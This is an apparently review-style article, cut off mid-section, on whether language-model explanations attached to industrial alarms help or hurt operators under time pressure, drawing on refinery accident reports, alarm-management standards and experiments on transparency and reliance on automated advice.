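# Do Machine-Written Explanations of Alarms Help or Hurt Operators Under Time Pressure?

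## Alarms, operators and machine-written explanations

An alarm signals that something in a running system is abnormal and that the operator, the person who supervises the system, must respond. Operators include plant controllers, air traffic controllers and the analysts who watch industrial networks for intruders, though security teams call their alarms alerts. A language model can now add a paragraph to an alarm that gives a probable cause, the reasons for suspecting it and a suggested response. When operators have minutes or seconds to act, this text may make them more accurate, or it may slow them down and lead them to accept advice they should reject. Very few experiments have combined generated text, working operators and time pressure, so most of the evidence comes from studies that had one or two of the three.

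Operators had trouble with alarms long before language models existed. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units during the morning but kept the catalytic cracking unit running. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into one of its vessels, whose outlet valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon, which ignited some 110 metres away and exploded roughly five hours after the trouble began.

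The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. Two operators had to deal with them, at a rate of one every 2.4 seconds, and did not work out that liquid was entering a vessel and could not leave it. HSE's 1997 report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the number of alarms among the failures, along with control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process.

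### Alarms and alarm floods

The standards ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, set the terms used for alarms in process plants. Both define an alarm as a sound or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, process deviation or other abnormal condition that requires a timely response. *Alarm Management*, a guide to the standards by the consultancy exida, explains this definition clause by clause. The definition excludes limits that only log data, messages for maintenance technicians, and notices that a pump has stopped as planned.

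An alarm alone does not diagnose the fault behind it. In *OperAItor* (2026), where language-model agents handle faults in a benchmark chemical process, 22 alarms inform the agents or an operator but do not determine a corrective action. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process, and the right intervention depends on the underlying condition, which may trigger several alarms.

People have long hoped that alarms could carry more than a tag and a number. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says alarms should "alert, inform and guide" operators and leave them enough time to respond. *Implementing Alarm Management per the IEC-62682 Standard*, from the control-system maker Yokogawa, goes further and says each alarm should ideally come with a possible root cause and a recommended response. Engineers can write such text in advance for individual alarms, but a language model can also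 write it on the spot, from current readings, for combinations of alarms that no engineer wrote up.

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes at each console, on the reasoning that an operator needs about that long to evaluate the situation, act, and watch the process recover. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. The lower threshold for ending a flood keeps a rate that hovers around ten from being counted as several separate floods. Operators can manage even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and when the alarms are simple, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

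These thresholds come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, which ISA still supports with new technical reports, and from the third edition of EEMUA 191, an industry guide. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 came out in December 2024 (Operations Engineer, *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems*, 2024).

ISA-18.2 also recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of its time in flood. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) pointed out in a 2024 accident report that this target allows about 7.2 hours of flood a month, all of which can fall on one operator's shift. The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, and ISA has told the board that it intends to, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

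The accident behind that recommendation closely resembles the one at Milford Haven. On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. One console received 3,712 alarms in the roughly twelve hours up to and just after the fire. Naphtha, a light flammable liquid, had overflowed from a tower in the Coker Gas Plant into a drum that feeds fuel gas to the furnaces. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. The console received 55 alarms between then and 6:17, when a board operator radioed the outside crew. The crew began to drain the drum, some of the liquid reached the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6:46.

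The most frequent alarm in the last hour and a quarter was for high flow from the Coker Gas Plant to the drum. At one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. The alarm was a clue to the source of the liquid, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve that fed naphtha to the plant stayed open until 7:04.

Operators at both refineries worked under severe time pressure without machine-written explanations. The accidents therefore show that operators needed help, but not whether a paragraph on the screen would have provided it. At Toledo, a sentence connecting the flow alarm to the rising level in the drum might have helped a great deal, but it would also have been one more thing to read at a console where an alarm arrived about every nine seconds.

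### Situation awareness and workload

The Toledo operators lacked what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The usual account, which goes back to the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. At Toledo, the operators needed to notice the drum's high-level alarm among dozens of others, recognise that the liquid was naphtha from the Coker Gas Plant, and foresee that it would reach the furnaces unless somebody closed a valve upstream. Researchers test the levels separately because an operator can notice an alarm without knowing what it means.

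The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) divides the response to an alarm into five stages. The operator perceives the signal, keeps it in view until accepting it, diagnoses the cause, plans a response and carries it out. A generated explanation mainly affects diagnosis and planning, and does little for an operator who never notices the alarm.

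Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Experimenters often measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which people rate mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. Time pressure means having less time than the task would take at one's own pace. An explanation could raise or lower workload, since it adds text to read and judge but may spare the operator a search through several displays.

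### From sensor readings to a paragraph

Designs differ, but a typical system has four stages: sensor data, a detector or classifier, an account of what drove its output, and a language model. In an invented example, a jacket of cooling water keeps a reactor from overheating, and instruments measure the reactor's temperature, the coolant flow, the coolant pump's pressure and the coolant valve's position.

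Suppose a detector is trained on months of normal operation to predict each reading from the others. For each reading, it divides the gap between the predicted and observed values by the typical size of that gap in normal operation, then squares the result. It raises an alarm when the sum of these squares passes 12.

| Reading | Expected | Observed | Typical gap | Gap ÷ typical gap | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
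| Coolant flow (m³/h) | 60 | 41 | 3.8 | 5 | 25 |
| Reactor temperature (°C) | 181 | 187 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pump pressure (bar) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | | 30 |

A classifier then compares the pattern with examples of known faults and returns probabilities of 0.72 for a blocked strainer (the filter in the coolant line), 0.19 for a coolant valve stuck partly shut, and 0.09 for everything else.

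Next the system needs material for an explanation, such as attribution scores, which divide a model's output among its inputs. In this toy detector, the scores are the last column of the table, and coolant flow accounts for 25 of the 30 points. A neural network's output is generally not a simple sum of contributions from each input, so engineers often use Shapley values. A reading's Shapley value is the change it makes to the output, averaged over every order in which the readings could be added. The values sum to the difference between the output and a chosen baseline. An attribution score measures how much a reading affected the model's output, not whether it caused the fault.

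The other kind of material is text retrieved from the plant's procedures, manuals and incident logs. The software searches these documents for passages that match the suspected fault and copies the best matches into the language model's input. The input also contains the readings, the probabilities, the attribution scores and an instruction to explain the alarm briefly. The language model then generates the explanation.

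This last step does not guarantee that the prose matches the computation that raised the alarm. The model can drop the 0.19, state a probability as fact, or add a plausible detail that no instrument recorded.

On the operator's screen the same event could take three forms. A bare alarm looks like this:

> 14:32:07. PRIORITY 1. TI-204 HIGH. Reactor temperature 187 °C (limit 185 °C).

An alarm with a recommendation adds a diagnosis and an action:

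> Probable cause: blocked coolant strainer. Switch to the standby strainer and cut reactor feed to 70%.

An alarm with a recommendation and an explanation adds the reasons:

> Coolant flow has fallen from 60 to 41 m³/h in nine minutes, although the coolant valve is fully open and pump pressure is steady. This pattern points to a blocked strainer, not a pump fault. If the reactor keeps heating at 0.6 °C a minute, it will reach its automatic shutdown temperature of 195 °C in about 13 minutes.

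The recommendation is 16 words long. The reasons add almost 60 more and give the operator a cause and a forecast, which correspond to understanding and foreseeing.

But one of the reasons depends on the valve's reported position, and at Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open. If this valve is stuck partly shut while its instrument shows it open, the readings would look much the same and the paragraph would seem just as plausible, but switching strainers would not improve the coolant flow. The operator could tell the two faults apart from the pressure drop across the strainer. That check takes seconds if the figure is on the same display, but it could use up most of the 13 minutes if somebody has to walk out to the strainer with a gauge.

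### Products on sale in 2026

Vendors already sell tools built on parts of this design. On 2 September 2026, ControlRooms of Austin, Texas, announced a troubleshooting system for chemical and energy plants. According to its press release, published by Chemical Online as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, one component looks for anomalies across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms sound, and another proposes solutions using operating procedures, engineering documents and the same anomaly models. ControlRooms claims that its technology is live at more than 30 plants and that the new system can deliver value within 28 days. The company reports no test of whether operators diagnose faults more accurately with the advice than without it, and does not describe how the advice appears on screen.

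Dragos launched EmberAI, an assistant for security teams, in June 2026. The company says analysts can ask it about equipment, vulnerabilities and network activity in ordinary language, and that it ranks threats by their effect on operations and links detections to known attacker groups. These claims come from SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026), a short brief based on another outlet's report. Dragos also stresses that analysts keep the final decision, but how much protection that gives depends on how often they overrule the assistant when it is wrong.

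### Reliance, with a worked example

Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's recommendation, while trust is an attitude that people report when a researcher asks them. An operator may distrust a tool and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow. An operator with calibrated reliance follows the tool when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

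Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions, each between two options, such as shutting a unit down or keeping it running, and the AI's advice is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two options, an operator who rejects wrong advice chooses correctly.

| | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Correct decisions | Accuracy | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
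| Without explanations | 76 | 12 | 76 + 8 = 84 | 84% | 60% |
| With explanations | 79 | 16 | 79 + 4 = 83 | 83% | 80% |

With explanations, the operator accepts four in five wrong recommendations, up from three in five, but overall accuracy drops by only one point. A researcher who reported only accuracy might therefore conclude that explanations make no difference. Following every recommendation would score 80%, and the operator now adds three points to that, down from four.

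The result also depends on how good the advice is. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the rate at which the operator follows right ones and *b* the rate for wrong ones. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

In the example, explanations raise *a* by 3.75 percentage points and *b* by 20. When *p* is 0.8, the operator gains three correct decisions per hundred and loses four. The gain and loss cancel when *p* is about 0.84. If *p* were 0.9 and the operator's habits stayed the same, the explanations would raise accuracy by about 1.4 points. This arithmetic leaves out decision time and treats all errors as equal, but in a refinery, following one wrong recommendation can matter more than ignoring several right ones.

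People who disagree about generated explanations mostly hold one of three positions. The first is that explanations help, because an operator who can see the reasons for a recommendation understands the fault sooner and catches advice that does not fit it. The second is that they hurt, because fluent reasons take time to read and make wrong recommendations as persuasive as right ones. The third is that explanations improve decisions only when they let operators verify a recommendation faster than the operators could work out the problem alone.

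## The case that explanations help

To diagnose a fault, an operator has to infer its cause from readings on several displays. In the coolant example, the operator must notice the fall in flow, check that the valve is open and the pump still delivers pressure, and remember which fault produces that pattern. People who think explanations help point out that the software has done this work before the alarm appears. If the screen shows only the conclusion, the operator must accept "blocked coolant strainer" without checking it or repeat the diagnosis from the start. If it also shows the reasons, the operator can start from the finished diagnosis and look for weak points in it.

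Operators can also challenge the reasons in an explanation. An operator who knows that the valve's position sensor has stuck before can question the claim that the valve is fully open and reject the diagnosis based on it. A bare recommendation would not include that claim. If this argument is right, explanations should lead operators to follow more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. Explanations should also take little time to use, because checking an argument is usually quicker than building one.

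### The transparency model

Most of the evidence for this position comes from research on transparency, which means showing an operator, in any format, what an automated aid is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Many later experimenters used the model to design their displays. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

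| SAT level | What the display shows about the aid | Endsley's level | Coolant example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its state, goals and proposed action | Perceiving | Switch to the standby strainer |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Understanding | Flow has fallen, although the valve is open and pump pressure is steady |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | Foreseeing | Flow should recover within two minutes of the switch |

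The prediction in the last row is about the proposed action, unlike the shutdown forecast in the original coolant paragraph, so the operator can use it as a second check. If the flow stays at 41 m³/h after the switch, the strainer was probably not the cause.

Endsley's levels describe an operator's knowledge of the whole situation, while the SAT levels describe knowledge of the aid, so an operator could understand exactly why the software identified the strainer as the cause and still be wrong about the reactor. The SAT levels also don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That would leave out the reasoning, which takes up most of a typical generated explanation.

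They also expect workload to rise as a display gives the operator more to read, although the aid can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator. They do not expect transparency to always increase trust, because an operator who can see how an unreliable aid works should trust it less.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft, Isabella Gegoff and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have tested transparency in a series of experiments on drones and uncrewed land and water vehicles. Nearly all the participants were students, and the displays used graphs and symbols instead of generated text. The experiments had time limits, but in those described here people usually decided with plenty of time to spare.

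In each mission, the participant sends one of two vehicles to search an area. A map gives each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and discoverability (how easily outsiders could spot it), and lower is better for all three. Percentages show how much each figure counts in that mission. Symbols mark conditions such as rain, and a symbol on a vehicle's path raises or lowers one of its figures. An automated aid, the Recommender, labels one vehicle Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses Plan B.

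In an invented mission, travel time counts for 80%. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 34, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. The Recommender does not account for the storm and proposes vehicle 1. The low-transparency screen shows that proposal and a table whose tallest row is travel time. The high-transparency screen also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each figure and shows the Recommender's scores as bars, with a symbol above each bar for every condition the score includes. Vehicle 1's bar shows 30 and has no storm symbol, but the map shows a storm on its path, so a participant who compares the bar with the map can find the error in seconds.

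*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 undergraduates each completed 100 missions with each screen, with at most 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right in 75% of missions, and the students knew that it made mistakes. The overall accuracy in the table below is calculated from the first two rows and the Recommender's 75% reliability.

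| | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The students were more accurate, slightly faster and under slightly less strain with the high-transparency aid than with the low-transparency one. In 20 earlier practice missions without the aid, they chose correctly about 83% of the time. The low-transparency aid did not improve on that, and the high-transparency aid raised it by three or four percentage points. Even that gain may overstate the aid's benefit, because the students were still learning during practice.

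Almost all the improvement came from missions in which the advice was right. Overreliance hardly changed: students followed 28% of the wrong recommendations with the low-transparency screen and 27% with the high one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* nevertheless reports that transparency made students better at telling right advice from wrong. Its measure is sensitivity, written *d′*:

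*d′* = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With the averages in the table, the first term rises from 1.08 to 1.34 and the second moves only from −0.58 to −0.61. Sensitivity goes up by 0.29, and 0.26 of that comes from students following correct advice more often. (The published figures, which average the students' individual scores, are 1.81 and 2.15.) The students didn't catch more errors, though a reader who sees only that "sensitivity improved" could easily conclude that they did.

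Students could have found the errors, so this result counts against the argument that giving reasons helps people spot bad advice. One possible cause is that the graph came from the same faulty calculation as the recommendation. When the Recommender missed a storm, the green outline marking the better vehicle could appear around the wrong bar. A student who looked only at the outlines would see a graph that matched the advice, and had to go back to the map to catch the mistake.

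Still, the fuller screen in this experiment helped when the advice was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, which is a real benefit if the aid is usually right. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment in which greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity.

### More and less reliable aids

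*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two screens that both gave reasons. The medium-transparency screen showed the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each figure. The high-transparency screen also showed which conditions affected each score and by how much. The 193 participants, mostly students, had 60 seconds per mission and also had to judge whether the displayed information was accurate.

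When the recommended plan was right, participants both accepted it and judged the information correctly in 94% of missions with high transparency, compared with 88% with medium. Their correct decisions were also faster with high transparency (13.5 seconds compared with 18.0), and their average NASA-TLX workload scores were lower (53.0 compared with 57.6). Showing the reasoning saved time, probably because people no longer had to reconstruct it from the map.

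The benefit was greatest with the less reliable aid. The Recommender was reliable in 65% of missions for some participants and in 90% for others. With medium transparency, people made worse use of correct advice from the less reliable aid, but high transparency removed that difference. An operator with a mediocre diagnostic tool might benefit in the same way, since seeing its reasoning lets a person accept the good diagnoses without trusting the tool in general.

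With the more reliable aid, high transparency did not help people reject wrong advice any more than medium transparency did. They rejected 65% of it with high transparency and 67% with medium, whereas users of the less reliable aid rejected 76% with high transparency. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check less when an aid is usually right. This is a problem for alarm systems, because a plant will want the most reliable aid it can buy, and its operators may then rarely read the explanations critically.

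### Confidence ratings and a choice of screen

A display could show operators when advice needs closer checking. Just over half of the students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, and students changed their behavior from one mission to the next in response to them. Students rejected 74% of wrong advice under the lower label and 64% under the higher one, but they also followed less of the right advice under the lower label, 87% against 91%. The two effects roughly cancelled, and students with confidence labels did no better overall than those without. Students also made no better use of the graphs when the label showed low confidence.

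The coolant classifier's 0.72 for a blocked strainer is the same kind of information. It can make an operator more or less willing to agree, but it includes no details about the valve or the strainer that would help the operator work out which is at fault.

Confidence ratings can help operators when a low rating means the advice is probably wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its result with an earlier study of pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft. A confidence display made those pilots less likely to accept wrong advice, but the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it.

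Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings in a simulated task of steering a ship away from a collision. In another experiment, they put the explanation in the instructions instead, telling 72 psychology students which factors the aid considered, including the rule that a ship should pass behind the other. The students followed the aid's advice more often and performed better than participants in an earlier study. The aid's algorithm had also changed between the two studies, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. But the approach suits alarm work, because operators who learn an explanation in training don't have to spend time reading it during an emergency.

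Operators could also decide when they want reasons. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) expected people who asked for the fuller screen to study it more carefully. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants asked for it in only 39% and 43% of missions, although asking carried no penalty. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they rated difficult. In the second, 21 of the 88 never chose it. Having the choice did not make participants more accurate than having either screen imposed.

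More surprisingly, the imposed high-transparency screen didn't significantly improve sensitivity over the low one in either experiment. With the high-transparency screen, participants again followed more of the right advice, and in the second experiment they decided faster. Practice may have mattered. In the second experiment, each student used each screen for one block of 50 missions, in varying order. In the first block, students with the high-transparency screen did no better than those with the low one, but in the third block, after everyone had practised, they did better.

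Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two results with four earlier experiments on the same task, one of which also varied the time limit. Across all six, higher transparency raised sensitivity and trust, sped up correct decisions and lowered workload. It did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid. The pooled result is better evidence than any single experiment, and it includes the two disappointing ones. But all six came from one research group and used nearly the same screen, so they mainly show how students behave in this task.

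*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency made people with stronger control of their attention more accurate but did not help those with weaker control. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) again found that the fuller screen improved accuracy, speed and workload. In that study, prompts to slow down and check the display had no effect on accuracy among participants whose trust was poorly calibrated.

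### Reasons without a recommendation

Nearly all of this research presented the reasons together with a recommendation, so it is hard to tell how much the reasons would help alone. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. Its 142 students saw no extra information, the Recommender's final scores, or the scores and how they were worked out. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

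When students received recommendations, those who also had extra information chose the right vehicle in 91% of missions, significantly more often than those without it. Without recommendations, the extra information made no significant difference. This would suggest that reasons mostly help people use advice and do less for their own diagnosis, but the evidence for a difference between the two conditions is weak because the test for an interaction found no significant effect. Students did check the information slightly more closely when no recommendation came with it, judging its accuracy correctly 94% of the time, compared with 93% when one did.

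The experiment also complicates the claim that transparency saves time. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores and 15.7 seconds with the full working. Students were faster with the full working than with the final scores, but slower on average with either than with no extra information. They had an additional reason to read the information carefully, since they had to report after each mission whether it was accurate, and an operator may not have that duty. Even so, the comparison with no extra information is the relevant one for a control room that now shows bare alarms, and students took longer in this experiment when they were given reasons.

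### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of transparency across many tasks are mostly favourable. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes one experiment in which people got better at both rejecting wrong proposals and accepting right ones, a result the vehicle experiments generally did not find. It also reports that people responded faster to system upsets when using displays designed for transparency. According to Pharmer and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

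Bhaskara, in a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, was more cautious and noted that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best results. Rajabiyazdi (2023) dissents most clearly in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She found 46 eligible experiments but argued that many were too different to average together, since "transparency" could mean anything from an aid's status to its reasoning. She therefore grouped experiments by how much information they added. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she reports that she could not conclude from one set of ten comparable experiments that transparency improves task performance on average.

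The disagreement is partly about which studies to combine. Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies, which gives them more statistical power, but an engineer can't use a large average effect across such varied displays to predict what a particular display will do. Rajabiyazdi's narrower comparison addresses that problem but has much less data, and finding no effect in ten experiments doesn't prove that none exists. She had also not yet assessed publication bias, which would tend to make transparency look better than it is.

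Rajabiyazdi's own experiment is closer to industrial alarms than the vehicle task is. A machine-learning model estimated the condition of parts of a hydraulic system, such as the pump and the cooler, and 24 chemical engineering students judged whether a part needed replacing. They saw attribution scores as a graph, the model's decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that presenting the model's rationale improved reliance, trust, task performance or workload. With 24 participants, she could easily have missed a modest benefit. But a language model would write its paragraph from these scores and rules, which helped the students little in raw form.

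### From graphs to paragraphs

Most of the displays in these studies were graphs, icons and short labels, so the results may not apply to written explanations. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their participants became faster with more information because it was shown graphically. Some earlier studies found longer decision times or no reduction in workload, but they typically presented the information as text, which may have given people more to process. If so, the savings in time and workload are the findings least likely to carry over to a generated paragraph.

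Layout may also matter for catching errors. In the vehicle task, every relevant condition had a fixed place above a bar, so a trained participant could spot the gap left by an omission. A paragraph has no fixed places, so if a language model leaves out the 19% chance of a stuck valve, the remaining sentences still read as a complete explanation. The bars also showed the figures the Recommender had actually used, right or wrong, which generated prose may not do.

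The students had up to 45 minutes of instruction and then saw the same layout dozens of times, and in at least one experiment the benefit appeared only after practice. Operators would get less practice with any one explanation, because the wording changes with each fault and serious faults are rare. But people already know how to read prose, and a language model can describe a combination of faults for which nobody has designed a graph.

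People used correct advice better when they could see which factors went into it and how, even with aids of differing quality, and this benefit seems the most likely to carry over to alarm explanations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that studies with trained staff, including nuclear plant crews and ship navigators, have generally favoured transparency too. A paragraph that names the fallen flow, the open valve and the steady pump pressure gives operators this kind of information. It is much more doubtful that they would use it to catch a wrong diagnosis, since the students in the vehicle experiments were generally no better at catching wrong advice, even with a display designed to make the errors visible.

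## The case that fluent explanations mislead

In the vehicle experiments, explanations shown as bars and symbols generally failed to help people catch wrong advice. Critics of generated explanations expect prose to do worse, because readers use the quality of a text to judge whether it is true.

Between colleagues this habit works fairly well. Someone who is guessing at a fault tends to hesitate or leave gaps, so an orderly and detailed diagnosis is some evidence of a correct one. A language model produces orderly prose whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much the reader should then learn from it:

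odds that the diagnosis is right after reading = odds before reading × (chance of fluent text if right ÷ chance of fluent text if wrong).

If the software produces fluent text 99% of the time whether its diagnosis is right or wrong, the fluency should not change an operator's confidence in the diagnosis. But suppose the operator reads the text as if a colleague had written it, and assumes that fluent text is three times as likely when the diagnosis is right as when it is wrong. If the coolant classifier gives a 72% probability of a blocked strainer, the operator ends up about 89% sure without having learned anything more about the strainer.

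The explanation may also contain facts worth checking, such as the valve's position, and an operator who checks them learns something. The critics claim that many operators won't check them. If so, explanations should make operators more confident and more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations, without helping them tell which are right.

### Longer text, more confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how explanations affect people's confidence in a language model's answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In one set of experiments, 179 people recruited online saw a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as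 "I am somewhat sure".

Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones more confident than none. To test whether the extra confidence was justified, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

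The models' internal probabilities for their own answers did much better on the same measure, at about 0.75 to 0.78. The software therefore contained useful information about its reliability, but most of it was missing from the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Developers tune language models on human ratings, and raters prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so the models may become more convincing than they should be.

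In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 online participants answered hard factual questions with help from a language model. The model's answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and came with or without an explanation. Participants agreed with 67.2% of right answers without an explanation and 78.2% with one. For wrong answers, agreement rose from 78.2% without an explanation to 82.8% with one.

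Participants also paid some attention to whether the explanations were consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. Checking for contradictions is sensible, but it doesn't protect readers from the other nine explanations, which were wrong but consistent.

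An explanation also made people less curious. Without one, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer and 65.3% about a wrong one, compared with about 28% in both cases when they had an explanation. Even when people do ask, a conversation may not help much. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared two ways of explaining a prediction model, a conversational language-model assistant and a fixed set of questions and answers. People who used the assistant identified the model's errors about as well as those who used the fixed set (average scores of 0.34 and 0.31, p = .55). The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

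None of these studies involved operators or time pressure, and the participants often knew little that they could check the text against. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time and scored no better than the model. An engineer who knows the plant has more knowledge to check an explanation against.

### Three styles of explanation against none

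*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether generated explanations improve decisions. The experiment, led from the US Army Research Laboratory, had no operators and no time limit. Its 320 participants, recruited online, each made 20 decisions after six practice ones. Half judged from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class.

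All participants saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in about 72 to 76% of the income cases and 67 to 69% of the student cases. One group in each task saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation in one of three styles, which the researchers produced by changing the last line of the prompt. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

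| Condition | Instruction to GPT-4o | Reliance compared with prediction alone | Participants more accurate than the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | No explanation shown | | 30.0% |
| Neutral | Explain the prediction | Higher (p = .03) | 31.2% |
| Low persuasion | Explain briefly in a persuasive style | Higher, but not significantly (p < .09) | 22.5% |
| Extreme persuasion | Explain in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style" | No clear difference | 23.8% |

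Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive text would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not change detectably (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = .44). If explanations had no effect, differences at least this large would occur in about 44% of such experiments. Reliance did change, but the clearest rise came from the neutral text, and the propaganda seems to have put people off. This makes the result more relevant to alarms, since operators would normally get neutral explanations rather than propaganda. The differences in the last column of the table were not statistically significant.

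Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. The critics expect this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the overall rise, because the analysis was exploratory and they charted the split without testing it.

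The accuracy result is also compatible with a small benefit, though it is stronger evidence against a large one. If the AI is right 70% of the time and explanations raise reliance by five percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people in each condition could easily miss. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise by more than twice as many points as reliance on right ones.

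It also understates how long explanations take, because the timer started only after the full text had appeared. The text appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete. When they saw the prediction alone, the timer started at once. Between words, the software did not pause three quarters of the time, and otherwise paused for up to a quarter of a second. If it chose each pause separately at random, a neutral explanation of about 190 words, the length of one published example, took around 12 seconds to appear. The students in one of the vehicle experiments made a whole decision in less time than that.

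People who read the extreme explanations responded more slowly than the others, even though most of the reading probably happened before the timer started. For the same reason, the neutral explanations may have caused a delay that the recorded times don't include.

GPT-4o is an old model now, and a better one would make fewer wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that persuasiveness varied with the instructions in much the same way, but they did not test the newer models' text on people.

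### Explanations of the wrong prediction

If explanations persuade because they are fluent, an explanation of something else should persuade nearly as well as the right one. Psychologists call these explanations placebic, after the placebo pill, because they have the form of a reason without the relevant content. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues of how people respond to justifications that contain no information.

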